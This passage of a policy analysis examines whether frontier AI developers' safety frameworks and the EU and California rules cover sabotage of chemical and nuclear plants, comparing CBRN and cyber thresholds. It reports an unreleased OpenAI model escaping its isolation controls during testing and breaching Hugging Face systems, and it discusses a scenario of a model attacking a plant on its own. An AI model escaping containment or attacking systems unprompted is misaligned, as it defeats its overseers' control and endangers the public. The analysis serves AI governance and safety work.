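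None of this matters unless a facility release is among the reference scenarios, which the framework doesn't describe. Google deems a model acceptable if it reaches none of the framework's levels, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to the risk scenarios. That inference works for the scenarios Google has tested, but if none of them involves a plant, a model could be excellent at case C and still pass.

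Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) explains that staff used public literature, case studies, expert surveys and their own judgment to look for scenarios in which the model could give attackers meaningful uplift. They estimated the harm in each scenario to decide which ones to prioritize, and described the estimates as highly uncertain. The report doesn't name the scenarios. Google also considered an outside laboratory trial that involved novices in "a biological threat scenario," but the report doesn't describe that scenario either.

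Google also tested Gemini 3 Pro in all four CBRN domains. Experts divided each red-teaming scenario into stages and checked whether the model's answers would help an attacker more than the web would. In the nuclear domain, they found that the answers were mostly accurate and actionable but contained little new information. Readers can't tell whether the experts asked about a bomb or a reactor, so the result may or may not apply to case D.

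Two details of the report suggest that plants were not a priority. Google describes the domain as CBRN "information risks," which would fit case C, where the model only gives advice, better than cases A and B, where the attack is a hack. Google also studied attacks on critical national infrastructure as part of its cyber work, alongside ransomware and espionage, and staff who wanted to model case A would probably have started there.

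Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has separate sections for CBRN threat modeling and for the two levels. Under the robustness of safeguards, it has a heading for "Chemical & Biological Harm" but none for radiological or nuclear harm. Google may therefore focus its safeguard testing on fewer threats than its definition covers.

### xAI's similar wording

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since June 30, has the same phrase as Google's about developing, preparing "and/or" executing a CBRN threat. The stated aim is broad as well. xAI wants to reduce the risk that its models help a malicious actor seriously injure people, and it mentions "large-scale violence" in addition to weapons of mass destruction. A deliberate gas release that kills 200 people is large-scale violence by most standards.

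xAI describes more specific safeguards. Its models apply heightened protection when a user's prompt shows an intent to develop, use or spread weapons of mass destruction, including CBRN agents. xAI's example is a request about making common chemical warfare agents. A more basic safeguard, training models to decline requests that show clear criminal intent, could stop an attacker in case A or C who reveals the plan, but an insider who asks ordinary-sounding questions about process safety would reveal much less.

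xAI acknowledges that its risk domains may overlap, which is a point in favor of the broad reading. But it also reasons that better hacking ability "does not significantly alter the risk" of a model enabling the production of biohazardous agents. That is plausible for production. In case A, however, hacking ability is what causes the chemical harm, so a developer can't estimate the two risks separately. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, before the current framework took effect, the company assessed CBRN and cyber capabilities under separate headings.

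| Developer | CBRN risk as defined | What its tiers or levels measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Enabling CBRN "attacks or accidents" | Help with known biological or chemical threats and with novel threats |
| Google | Assisting the development, preparation "and/or execution" of a CBRN threat | Uplift in reference scenarios that the framework doesn't describe |
| xAI | Same as Google | The framework mentions tiers but doesn't set them out |

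### Whether practice narrows the definitions

An opponent of the broad reading can reply that it puts too much weight on a few words. Developers show what they mean by CBRN risk when they write tiers, choose tests and build filters, and most of that visible work concerns weapons and agents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an overview of industry testing, gives "facilitating the development" of CBRN weapons as an example of what the tests look for. Developers may also have copied the definitions without thinking much about their scope. OpenAI adopted the Code's definition, and xAI's has the same key phrase as Google's. xAI's sentence about reviewing its risk tiers is identical to one in OpenAI's framework, even though xAI publishes no tiers. Such text is weak evidence that anyone at these companies decided to cover attacks on chemical or nuclear plants.

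This is probably an accurate description of what developers had in mind, but it doesn't follow that the definitions exclude facility releases. OpenAI's definition explicitly includes nuclear attacks, even though no tier measures help with them. OpenAI also says that it "principally" builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, which describes a priority within a wider category. A missing tier shows that a developer isn't measuring a risk, which may be because the risk is hard to measure or a low priority.

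Google and xAI wrote their own frameworks, so their practice is good evidence of what they meant by "execution." But developers who sign the Code accept a definition they didn't write, and they can't narrow it simply by testing less. If the EU's AI Office, which oversees these models, reads "release" and "materials" broadly, a signatory's tests can cover less than the definition does.

Under the Code, a broad reading would not add much work at first. Signatories have to develop "appropriate" scenarios for each risk, and Samwald and colleagues don't specify how many or how detailed these should be. A developer could write one scenario about an insider at a gas plant, ask process-safety engineers how much a model would help the insider, and conclude that the plant's protections keep the risk low. The AI Office could then examine that reasoning, which would not exist if the developer had assumed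 from the start that CBRN covered only weapons.

It is less clear whether the developer would also need a new tier. For each of the four listed risks, signatories must define measurable tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. A developer with tiers only for biological and chemical weapons can argue that it has met this requirement, because CBRN counts as a single risk and the Code doesn't require a tier for every part of it. But signatories must also justify how their tiers or other criteria ensure that each risk is acceptable. If CBRN risk includes facility releases, the developer can't use a tier based on making toxic agents to show that the risk of such releases is acceptable. It would need either another tier or a separate argument that this risk is small.

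## The view that attacks on facilities belong under cyber risk

In three of the four test cases, the attacker hacks into the site. People who take the cyber view think this is the step that matters. The toxic gas or reactor fuel is already there, so a model's knowledge of chemistry adds little to the danger, but a model that can find a way into the site's network might add a great deal. They conclude that a developer should measure hacking skill and build safeguards around it, without having to decide whether a tank of chlorine is a weapon.

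### The case for one threshold covering every target

Many of the skills needed to break into a chemical plant's network would also work on a bank, a hospital or a reactor. A developer that wrote a separate threshold for each kind of target would need a long list and would still miss any target it hadn't thought of. A single hacking threshold requires safeguards once the model is dangerous to any target. A filter that stops a model from writing an attack on a controller works regardless of what the controller is connected to.

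The cyber view is especially useful for case D. The reasons developers give for having no nuclear threshold are about bomb-making. None of them affects a hacking threshold, because an attacker can hack a nuclear site's network like any other.

Developers also already use their cyber thresholds. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and other models High for cyber. In August 2026, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, so it paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Evaluators would have to invent tests for a new threshold on releases from facilities, and a developer might wait years before trusting the results enough to pause work.

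### The current cyber thresholds

OpenAI uses nearly the same wording in its two frameworks. Tier 2 in the Frontier Governance Framework matches High in the Preparedness Framework, except that Tier 2 specifies help to small organizations, and Tier 3 matches Critical. Google has one cyber level and Meta has three outcomes. Some of the thresholds refer to zero-days, which are flaws the software maker doesn't yet know about.

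| Developer | Level or outcome | What a model has to do to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tier 1 | Offer no more than public resources do, or give "material technical assistance" with known attack methods |
| OpenAI | High (Tier 2) | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
| OpenAI | Critical (Tier 3) | Develop zero-day exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
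| Google | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with "high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta | Cyber 1 | Make it much easier or cheaper to carry out an attack that causes "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" |
| Meta | Cyber 2 | Find and exploit critical zero-days in popular software automatically, with harm on the same scale |
| Meta | Cyber 3 | Enable fraud, extortion and scams with harm on the same scale |

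Two of the companies mention infrastructure or something close to it when they define cyber risk. OpenAI defines cyber offense as enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems." This definition appears in its summary of how it meets the EU Code, which requires signatories to assess four risks, including cyber offence. xAI (2026) includes attacks on "systems of infrastructural or national security importance" in its definition but publishes no cyber tiers.

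The Preparedness Framework comes closest to mentioning a plant. OpenAI justifies the Critical threshold by warning that a lone actor could cause a catastrophe by "hacking military or industrial systems." The control system of a chemical plant is an industrial system, so case A is close to what OpenAI had in mind. But this rationale applies only to the Critical threshold. For the High threshold, OpenAI is concerned that automation could increase the volume of existing attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

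Whether a particular plant is a "critical system" is less certain. A reactor or a large chemical works would count on most definitions, but a small site with one dangerous tank might not. "Large-scale" and "sophisticated" also don't fit a simple attack on a single plant well. The best reply is that "large-scale" can refer to the harm. OpenAI's governance framework counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths as severe, so an attack that kills 200 people could be large in that sense even if the attacker hacked only one network.

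OpenAI may soon change its wording. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said in August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. This followed the Astra evaluation and a breach in which another unreleased OpenAI model got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### Anthropic's policy and case A

Treating attacks on facilities as a cyber risk covers them only if the developer has a cyber threshold, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has none. Hacking skill alone, however advanced, would not take a model past any of the policy's four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The other two concern misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and AI systems that automate research in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI itself.

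The only threshold left for case A is the one for non-novel weapons, which covers a hacked gas tank only if one reads "obtain and deploy" very broadly. If plant attacks belong under cyber risk, the policy does not cover case A at all. Nor does it cover case D, since it no longer mentions nuclear or radiological weapons.

A model might cross the research threshold at about the same time as it becomes superb at hacking. Anthropic recommends that developers then argue that no user will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by any method. But only research ability triggers this recommendation, and a release from a facility that kills 200 people would fall far short of the policy's definition of catastrophic harm.

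Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for hacking, but the company addresses it in other documents. Its separate compliance framework for California's AI transparency law describes how it assesses and mitigates cyber offense, and a policy proposal it published in June 2026 lists offensive cyber operations as one of four categories of catastrophic risk. The company therefore seems to accept that hacking can be catastrophic. Anthropic describes its main policy as "not designed to be comprehensive", and separate documents deal with legal requirements that go beyond it or differ from it.

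It matters to some extent which document contains the cyber commitments, though a defender of the cyber view could say it doesn't. Anthropic wrote the compliance framework to satisfy a law and can narrow it if the law changes, whereas the scaling policy sets out the risks that Anthropic has chosen to prioritize. That choice is consistent with industry practice as the Frontier Model Forum described it in 2025. The Forum reported only that every member's framework included at least two of three domains: CBRN, cyber and autonomous behavior.

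### Hacking skill and physical harm

Most of these thresholds depend on how well a model finds and exploits flaws, how well defended the target is and how much the model can do alone. OpenAI uses all three measures. Meta adds cost and time. For Cyber 2, the model has to find flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find, on average. These are reasonable measures of hacking skill, but a model's scores on them don't show whether anything would leak if the model hacked a chemical plant.

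Only Google and Meta include the harm in the threshold, and neither specifies a release of toxic or radioactive material. In Meta's threat scenario for Cyber 1, the attacker's example goals are holding a company to ransom and stealing its critical intellectual property. Because "significant financial loss" is enough to meet the outcome, evaluators can complete their assessment without considering casualties. Meta might rate a model as high risk if it can carry out a full attack on a simulated corporate-scale network without triggering the standard defenses. That test is demanding, but stealing a company's files is a different task from releasing toxic gas from a tank that has a safety system and mechanical relief valves.

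The Frontier Model Forum describes the harm similarly, as attacks on several critical systems at once that lead to "widespread disruption to essential services." A power cut fits that description well, but a release from one plant might kill people who live nearby while disrupting almost no services.

Supporters of the cyber view can argue that the missing harm test is an advantage. If a model reaches the High threshold because it can break into corporate networks, OpenAI has to build safeguards even if the model could never cause a chemical or radioactive release. This makes the threshold cautious, and nobody has to predict which of thousands of possible targets an attacker will choose.

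This is a good reply when hacking is the hardest part of the attack. Suppose one model is excellent at hacking but weak on chemical processes. It takes over a plant's control system, but the separate safety system and the mechanical valves keep the gas in. A second model is mediocre at hacking but can explain in detail how a plant's protections depend on one another, and a group that has already got into the network uses it for advice. The second model could be more dangerous to the people living nearby, yet only the first would reach a cyber threshold.

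The cyber category gives a developer no reason to test a model's engineering knowledge, even if the model is also a strong hacker. A supporter could argue that the two skills probably go together, because models tend to improve at many technical subjects at once. That may be true of the largest general models.

Plants also run different software from offices. Meta tests for Cyber 2 on "popular" code, while a plant's control system may run specialist products that few people outside industry have heard of. Meta partly deals with this by counting code as "popular" if exploiting it could plausibly lead to widespread casualties or significant financial loss. Control software used in many hazardous plants could meet that definition, if an evaluator thought to include it.

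### Cases A, B and D once a model passes the threshold

Case A fits OpenAI's cyber thresholds much better than its chemical ones. A model that automates operations against reasonably hardened targets could plausibly help someone hack a gas plant, and OpenAI doesn't deploy such a model externally without safeguards against misuse. Since OpenAI has rated several models High, those safeguards should exist today, even if it has never considered gas plants. The same safeguards protect against Case D.

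OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. That is far more harm than any of the test cases involves. But a model is rated High based on its capabilities, and evaluators don't have to show that a particular attack would kill thousands.

Google's thresholds depend partly on the severity of the harm, so it matters which category a plant attack falls under. Google has a lower "tracked" level for CBRN, which might cover an attack that kills 200 people, but it has none for cyber. If Google's staff judged 200 deaths to be less than severe and treated case A as a cyber risk, a model that helped with it would not reach any level. Google writes that it may add tracked levels for other risks, which would solve this problem.

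Google also assumes that society could adapt to cyber threats, which fits attacks on plants poorly. It cites the potential for "automated cyber-defense and social adaptation" after a theft to explain why it doesn't recommend tighter protection for the weights of models with strong cyber skills. For CBRN, it stresses how hard it is to build defenses against certain threats. A plant attack has features of both, because the owner can patch the network but people who live next to a storage tank can't do much to adapt. The assumption has no practical effect for now, because Google recommends the same security level for both categories.

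Case B is harder to place because no human has to be in charge of the attack. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that finds and exploits flaws "without human intervention", so a model that acts alone can still fall in the cyber category. OpenAI also has a research category called long-range autonomy, which covers the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Once a model is High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment. Together, these provisions cover case B fairly well.

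The hacking half of case B already has a real example. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint from October 2026, describes tests of models' cyber abilities with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The incident shows that a model can break into an outside organization that no human selected. It is not evidence that a model could cause a release, because no industrial site was involved.

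The other companies' cyber categories fit case B less well. Google treats cyber as a misuse risk, which it defines as threat actors using a model to cause harm, and xAI focuses on scenarios in which models act "in concert with human actors." Both descriptions arguably apply if a person starts the attack and then lets the model carry it out alone. If the model chooses the plant on its own, the developer would have to use its misalignment or loss of control category. California's law, by contrast, explicitly mentions cyberattacks conducted without meaningful human oversight.

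### Case C, in which nobody hacks anything

A cyber threshold doesn't cover the insider in case C, who defeats a plant's protections by hand with a model's advice. The model answers questions about process safety but doesn't find software flaws or write exploits. Its answers could look the same as those it gives an engineer trying to prevent an accident.

One reply is that a model adds little for insiders, because they already have access and often know the plant. This is probably right for many employees, but a driver or a cleaner may be able to walk up to the equipment without knowing how the layers of protection work. The insider in case C would have failed without the model's advice.

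A supporter of this view could also argue that plant owners should handle insider threats, since they can vet staff and limit what each worker can access. These measures help whether or not the insider uses AI, and an AI developer can't replace them. But they have weakened in the United States, because the federal program that checked chemical workers against the terrorist watchlist ended in 2023.

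The most defensible position is to concede case C and divide the work, with hacked plants under cyber and insiders under another category, but some attacks don't fit neatly into either. Suppose an employee uses a valid login to change settings they aren't allowed to touch. Many security teams would call that a cyber incident, yet the employee has exploited no software flaw, and a model's score on hacking tests would be a poor measure of how much it could help them. An attack that combines hacking with help from an insider would fall partly under each category, and if a developer has separate cyber and CBRN teams, neither might have assessed the whole attack.

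### Plants with weak defenses

The most serious gap in the cyber view concerns plants that are easy to hack. Half of OpenAI's High threshold specifies "reasonably hardened targets", and both halves of its Critical threshold require hardened ones. Hardened targets are a better test of hacking skill, but sabotage of a poorly defended plant can endanger the people nearby just as much.

An inexperienced attacker might try to break into a gas plant's network through a flaw that researchers published years ago and the owner never fixed. The published method fails at first, but with a model's help the attacker finds the problem and gets in. OpenAI's governance framework places "material technical assistance" with known attack methods in Tier 1, the lowest tier. The model's help could therefore make the difference between a failed attack and one that kills 200 people without reaching a threshold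 that calls for stronger safeguards.

The other half of the High threshold, about automating the discovery and exploitation of relevant flaws, does not require the targets to be hardened. A model that automatically scanned for poorly secured plants and broke into them might reach High this way, but one that only helped a person use a known method would not, because it would have automated neither discovery nor exploitation.

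OpenAI rates a model High for chemical risk if it helps a novice create a known threat, but its cyber tiers have no equivalent for a novice who uses a known attack. A plausible reason is that low-skill cyberattacks with known methods happen all the time and most do limited damage. At a hazardous plant, however, the damage depends on what the site holds and how well its other protections work, and very little on how sophisticated the attack was.

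The simplest reply from proponents of the cyber view is that the gap closes as models improve. A model that can help with easy targets will usually have a successor that can handle harder ones, and OpenAI's leading models had already reached High by August 2026. But this reply covers only the newest models from companies that have tiers. It leaves out smaller models below the threshold, as well as models from xAI, which acknowledges that frontier models can already give attackers meaningful uplift but publishes no level at which stronger safeguards would follow. Even a model rated High may still answer simple questions about known flaws, because its safeguards have to allow for the many defenders who ask them.

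As with known chemical weapons, a model adds risk if it helps attackers succeed who would otherwise have failed. This is true even if the methods are public, so their availability alone does not support another reply, that the model adds nothing new. Such help is plausible for an attack on a neglected plant, but this is an empirical question that depends on how many hazardous plants are both poorly defended and able to release dangerous material once an intruder is inside.

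Better wording could solve part of the problem. Meta's Cyber 1 scenario, for example, assumes security practices "typical for that class of environment", so the standard depends on the kind of site. If hazardous plants were typically poorly defended, a model could meet the standard there with less skill than it would need against a bank. But attackers can look for plants with weaker defenses than is typical, and Meta's list of relevant abilities refers to "hardened enterprise scale environments", which suggests that its evaluators have well-defended companies in mind. Google's wording avoids the problem because its cyber level depends on expected harm and includes no condition about the target's defenses.

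The last reply is that a badly defended plant is its owner's problem to fix. If a beginner with a chatbot can get in, so can a competent criminal without one, and better security would stop both. OpenAI's blueprint takes this position on cyber risk in general. It calls on governments to require users of AI to secure the systems they control, and it recommends that defenders get advanced AI before offensive capabilities become widely available. This is good advice for plant owners, but it doesn't show that a developer can leave easy targets out of its thresholds. New models come out every few months, while the blueprint describes weak access controls and underfunded maintenance as problems that "have persisted for decades".

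A developer could close much of this gap without a new chemical or nuclear threshold by adding a condition to its cyber tiers. The condition would cover models that help unskilled attackers use known methods against sites where an intrusion could kill many people. Evaluators would then need chemical and nuclear experts to identify those sites and determine what an intruder could do there, even though a purely cyber threshold was supposed to make such experts unnecessary.

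## The view that general duties to identify risks cover what no category names

Supporters of the cyber view could cover neglected plants by adding a condition to an existing tier, but the next unexpected kind of attack would require another condition. A fourth view is that developers shouldn't rely on such additions, because several developers have also promised to look for severe risks that aren't on their lists. A developer that keeps this promise should identify the risk of facility releases even if nobody considered them when writing the thresholds.

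### Why a list is not enough

A framework's categories reflect the dangers its writers already took seriously. But a general-purpose model can help with almost any technical task, so an attacker may choose a task that no evaluator has examined. Case C, which involves neither weapon-making nor hacking, is an example. If a developer lists dangers only after someone has thought of them, the list will always be a little out of date.

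In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face while the company's new monitoring wasn't running on it. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained the gap in monitoring by saying that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Hacking was already a tracked category, so adding categories wouldn't have helped. The incident shows that developers can be wrong about their own models, which is a reason to search for risks they don't expect. It also counts against the view that general duties cover unnamed risks, because the search would be done by the same people who misjudged the model.

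### The search that the EU Code requires

Signatories of the EU Code must always assess CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a separate procedure for finding other risks, which starts with listing risks that could stem from the model, based on five broad types: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples that signatories must draw on, and "risks of major accidents" and risks to critical sectors or infrastructure both fit a sabotaged plant.

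"Major accident" has an established meaning in EU law. The Seveso III Directive, which regulates sites that hold dangerous substances, uses the term for serious emissions, fires and explosions at those sites. The Code doesn't cite the directive, and "accident" normally excludes sabotage. Even so, a signatory that considers major accidents would have to think about chemical plants, which could easily lead it to ask whether someone could cause such an event on purpose.

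Signatories must also consider outside information, such as published research, incident databases, expert interviews, near misses involving similar models and anything relevant from the AI Office. Someone reviewing the literature on chemical security would soon find that CISA treated chemical releases and theft as separate problems.

The next step is to analyze each risk on the list. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Scale is the hardest requirement for a leak at one plant to meet, as it is under the Code's CBRN definition. Other features count toward a risk without being essential. Case A has several: the harm comes quickly, the deaths are irreversible, one attacker can hurt hundreds of people, and the harm cascades, because a cyberattack, already a specified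 risk, sets off a chemical one.

Signatories then write scenarios for each systemic risk they have identified, estimate its probability and severity, and decide whether it is acceptable. For a risk outside the four specified ones, they may use other criteria if capability tiers aren't suitable. A developer without a good test for plant sabotage could therefore still assess the risk, for example by asking process-safety engineers for a structured judgment.

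This procedure could cover all four test cases, since the five types of risk don't depend on who attacks or how. METR's sample *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) follows the same design. A company using it would assess the four primary categories and any additional systemic risks specific to the model's capabilities.

The main weakness is that the signatory decides which risks are systemic. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the definitions it enforces still depend partly on the providers' own criteria, and that nothing compels providers to disclose their choices as choices. The second claim is slightly too strong for signatories of the Code, who must record key decisions in their risk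 assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. The AI Office could therefore ask a signatory why it left out facility releases, but the public would not necessarily see the answer.

### What Google, Microsoft and Anthropic promise

Google describes a similar sequence in less detail. Staff identify potential risks from internal taxonomies, expertise and outside research, analyze their characteristics, and decide which could be significant or severe. So far this has produced four domains: CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, and a combined domain for machine learning research and misalignment. Google says it is still assessing whether there are others and will update its approach "as appropriate." This promise is somewhat credible because Google has added categories since 2024. But it has written specific scenarios only for the four domains. A facility release would need either a new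 domain or a place among the existing scenarios, and Google gives no date or test for deciding.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is more specific about how the company looks for new risks. It lists open-ended red teaming (letting testers probe a model without a fixed target), horizon scanning, literature reviews, incident monitoring and conversations with outside experts. Microsoft then assesses how severe and likely each new risk is. If the risk threatens national security or public safety at scale, Microsoft manages it under the framework. Otherwise, Microsoft refers it to its broader AI governance program.

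Red teaming of this kind could plausibly find case C if one of the testers happened to be a process engineer. Microsoft's routine screening would be less likely to find it. The screening tests models for general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, and models that do well get a deeper assessment. A model that is good at plant sabotage might well trigger that assessment, but the evaluators would then examine only the capabilities that Microsoft already tracks.

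Anthropic makes a narrower promise to state, in each Risk Report, the criteria it used to decide which catastrophic risks to assess. It publishes these reports every three to six months, and each must cover at least the four threats in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Neither requirement obliges Anthropic to search for threats beyond those four.

The explanation is still useful because an outsider can apply the stated criteria to a facility release and check whether Anthropic has been consistent. But a release that kills 200 people would probably be ruled out at the start because it is far below Anthropic's bar for "catastrophic." A developer that searches for unlisted risks can find new ways of causing harm, but it will still leave out harms it has already defined as too small.

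Outside reviewers might not catch a threat that Anthropic has overlooked. Anthropic asks them to judge whether a Risk Report has enough information to assess the "identified" risks and to recommend ways to reduce them. They may also disagree with the report's key claims, so a reviewer who thought a threat was missing could say so, but nobody has specifically asked them to look for one.

### OpenAI's five criteria applied to case A

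OpenAI tracks a capability under its Preparedness Framework if the resulting risk meets five criteria. OpenAI has not published a decision on facility releases, so the results for case A below are a worked example.

| Criterion | What it requires | Case A |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path to severe harm that frontier AI enables | Probably met |
| Measurable | Evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm | Met for hacking, uncertain for process knowledge |
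| Severe | A plausible threat model involving thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not met by 200 deaths alone |
| Net new | An outcome that this attacker could not achieve at this scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021 | Met by definition |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel immediately or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Met |

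The first criterion became easier to meet in September 2026, when OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It is therefore plausible that a model could get an attacker into a plant's network. Astra's rating provides little information about the plant's other protections, but the criterion requires only that someone can identify a causal path.

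It is harder to judge whether the risk of sabotage can be measured. OpenAI already has tests for hacking, but someone would have to show that a test of process knowledge predicts what an attacker could do at a real plant. OpenAI might accept indirect evidence, as it does for chemical weapons.

Whether case A is severe enough depends on what the evaluators count. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, case A's 200 deaths would have to come with at least 1,800 grave injuries. Ten separate releases of the same size would also reach 2,000 deaths, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it adds incidents together. However, the criterion applies to a capability area, which can meet it with one plausible threat model that involves severe harm. The skills needed for case A might also enable a much larger release, and the Bhopal death toll shows that a chemical plant can cause harm on that scale. An evaluator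 who considered the worst plausible release could therefore reasonably reach a different answer from one who considered only case A.

If OpenAI decided that facility releases did not meet one of the criteria, it could still make them a research category, as it has with nuclear and radiological risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group would review any findings and could recommend changes, but no safeguard would follow automatically. The criteria may also change, because OpenAI is rewriting the framework.

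OpenAI's other framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, leads to a different answer about severity because it sets the threshold at 50 deaths, which case A easily exceeds. But OpenAI's process for identifying such risks has so far produced only the four categories that the EU Code specifies, with no catch-all for other risks.

The case of persuasion is a reason to worry about relying on such criteria. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025 because it did not meet the criteria for inclusion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. He accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but didn't think this excused OpenAI. By May 2026, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework had a category for harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI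 wrote that framework to meet legal requirements, and the EU Code names harmful manipulation. OpenAI appears to have restored a risk that its own criteria had excluded because a regulator listed it.

### What published reports reveal

The published reports show little sign that these processes have produced a scenario about a facility release. Anthropic's reports give the most information about how the company chooses threats. Its February 2026 report has an appendix of about two pages on threat model criteria. The misalignment argument in its August report, *Risk Report* (2026), includes the claim that "threat modeling is sufficient." That claim concerns misaligned models, so it doesn't establish whether the company has considered enough kinds of misuse.

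The August report's main threat models are misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. None is an attack on a facility. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found it odd that the report left out cyber risk. He understood the argument that hacking might not be catastrophic enough on its own, but thought Anthropic needed to deal with the risk in practice. His criticism also applies to case A, since the hack is only the first step and the gas causes the harm.

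Outside review has not filled the gap. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, a different subject. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request external reviews, had not requested one for the August report when Mowshowitz wrote about it.

Google's work on attacks against critical national infrastructure, in its Gemini 3 Pro report, comes closer, but the report doesn't name the scenarios, so they may or may not include a toxic release. OpenAI may have published less. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says the company has not published risk assessments it committed to, including for loss of control, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.

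Such a scenario may exist without appearing in the public record. Under the EU Code, signatories send full reports to the AI Office but publish only summaries, and they may remove details that would weaken their safeguards. A careful developer would remove a detailed scenario about sabotaging a chemical plant, but it could still disclose that it had considered facility releases and what it concluded, because neither fact would help an attacker.

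### Four ways to assign the risk

A developer that finds this risk still has to decide how to handle it. One option is to add a release scenario to the CBRN category. The best support for this is the EU Code, which requires developers to write scenarios and defines CBRN broadly, although Samwald and colleagues don't propose a scenario about plants. People who understand toxic and radioactive material would then assess the risk, and the scenario could cover the insider in case C. But those people would need help from process engineers and hackers, and they would have less time for work on pathogens. Safeguards based on the scenario might also block ordinary safety questions. To cover case D, OpenAI and Anthropic would need a nuclear or radiological threshold, which neither company now has.

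Putting the scenario under cyber would take less work for a company that already runs hacking tests, because evaluators could add a simulated plant and score what happens to the process after the break-in. Mowshowitz's criticism of Anthropic supports having a cyber threat model, but he doesn't discuss plants. Anthropic would first have to add a cyber category to its main policy. The larger drawback is that case C would remain uncovered.

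A threshold based on consequences would remove the need to choose a category. For example, a developer could require stronger safeguards whenever a model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths in one incident, whatever the method. All four test cases would qualify. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk already works roughly this way. In its June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with California's law, which also sets a casualty threshold but covers only harm caused by certain means.

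A consequence threshold is hard to apply because evaluators can't observe deaths in a test. They would have to predict which abilities could lead to deaths by writing scenarios and choosing which to include, and that list could also be incomplete. A signatory of the EU Code also couldn't use a death toll alone to define its tiers for CBRN or cyber risk, because those tiers must refer to model capabilities. A consequence threshold is probably more useful earlier in the process, for deciding which risks need a scenario, than for deciding when a model needs safeguards.

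The last option is for developers to state openly that their frameworks exclude facility releases and explain who should deal with them. OpenAI did this for persuasion, which it said it would handle through other policies, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Martino Lena proposes a related approach to AI safety in general, in which a public taxonomy would make developers' choices visible but leave those choices to them.

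A developer can easily state that its framework excludes facility releases, but doing so doesn't make any plant safer. It might even tell attackers where safeguards are weak, though a brief statement would reveal little that they couldn't learn by testing the model. Stating the exclusion is useful because other people can respond to it. Mowshowitz could dispute OpenAI's reasons for dropping persuasion because the company had published them, and plant owners or regulators could likewise object if a developer said that they were responsible for facility releases. Under the EU Code, however, a signatory could not exclude the risk just by saying so. It has to assess facility releases if they fall within the CBRN definition, and otherwise still has to consider them when it looks for other systemic risks.

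## Whether a sabotaged plant counts as a chemical or radiological weapon in law

Much of the disagreement so far would disappear if a plant sabotaged to harm its neighbors counted as a weapon. A developer whose chemical threshold covers only weapons would then already have to consider a hacked gas tank, and the narrow and broad views would differ only in wording. If such a plant is not a weapon, the narrow wording leaves out facility releases, which then need another category. This is partly a legal question in California, where the largest developers must publish a safety framework that addresses, among other risks, help with a "weapon."

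### What California's law counts as a catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The law's main duties fall on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk" and how they apply safeguards. The risks a framework must address therefore depend on the meaning of that phrase.

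The definition has a harm test and a test of what the model did. The harm test requires a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. All four test cases involve enough deaths. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing at least one of three things:

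- giving expert-level help with the "creation or release" of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 defines neither "weapon" nor "cyberattack."

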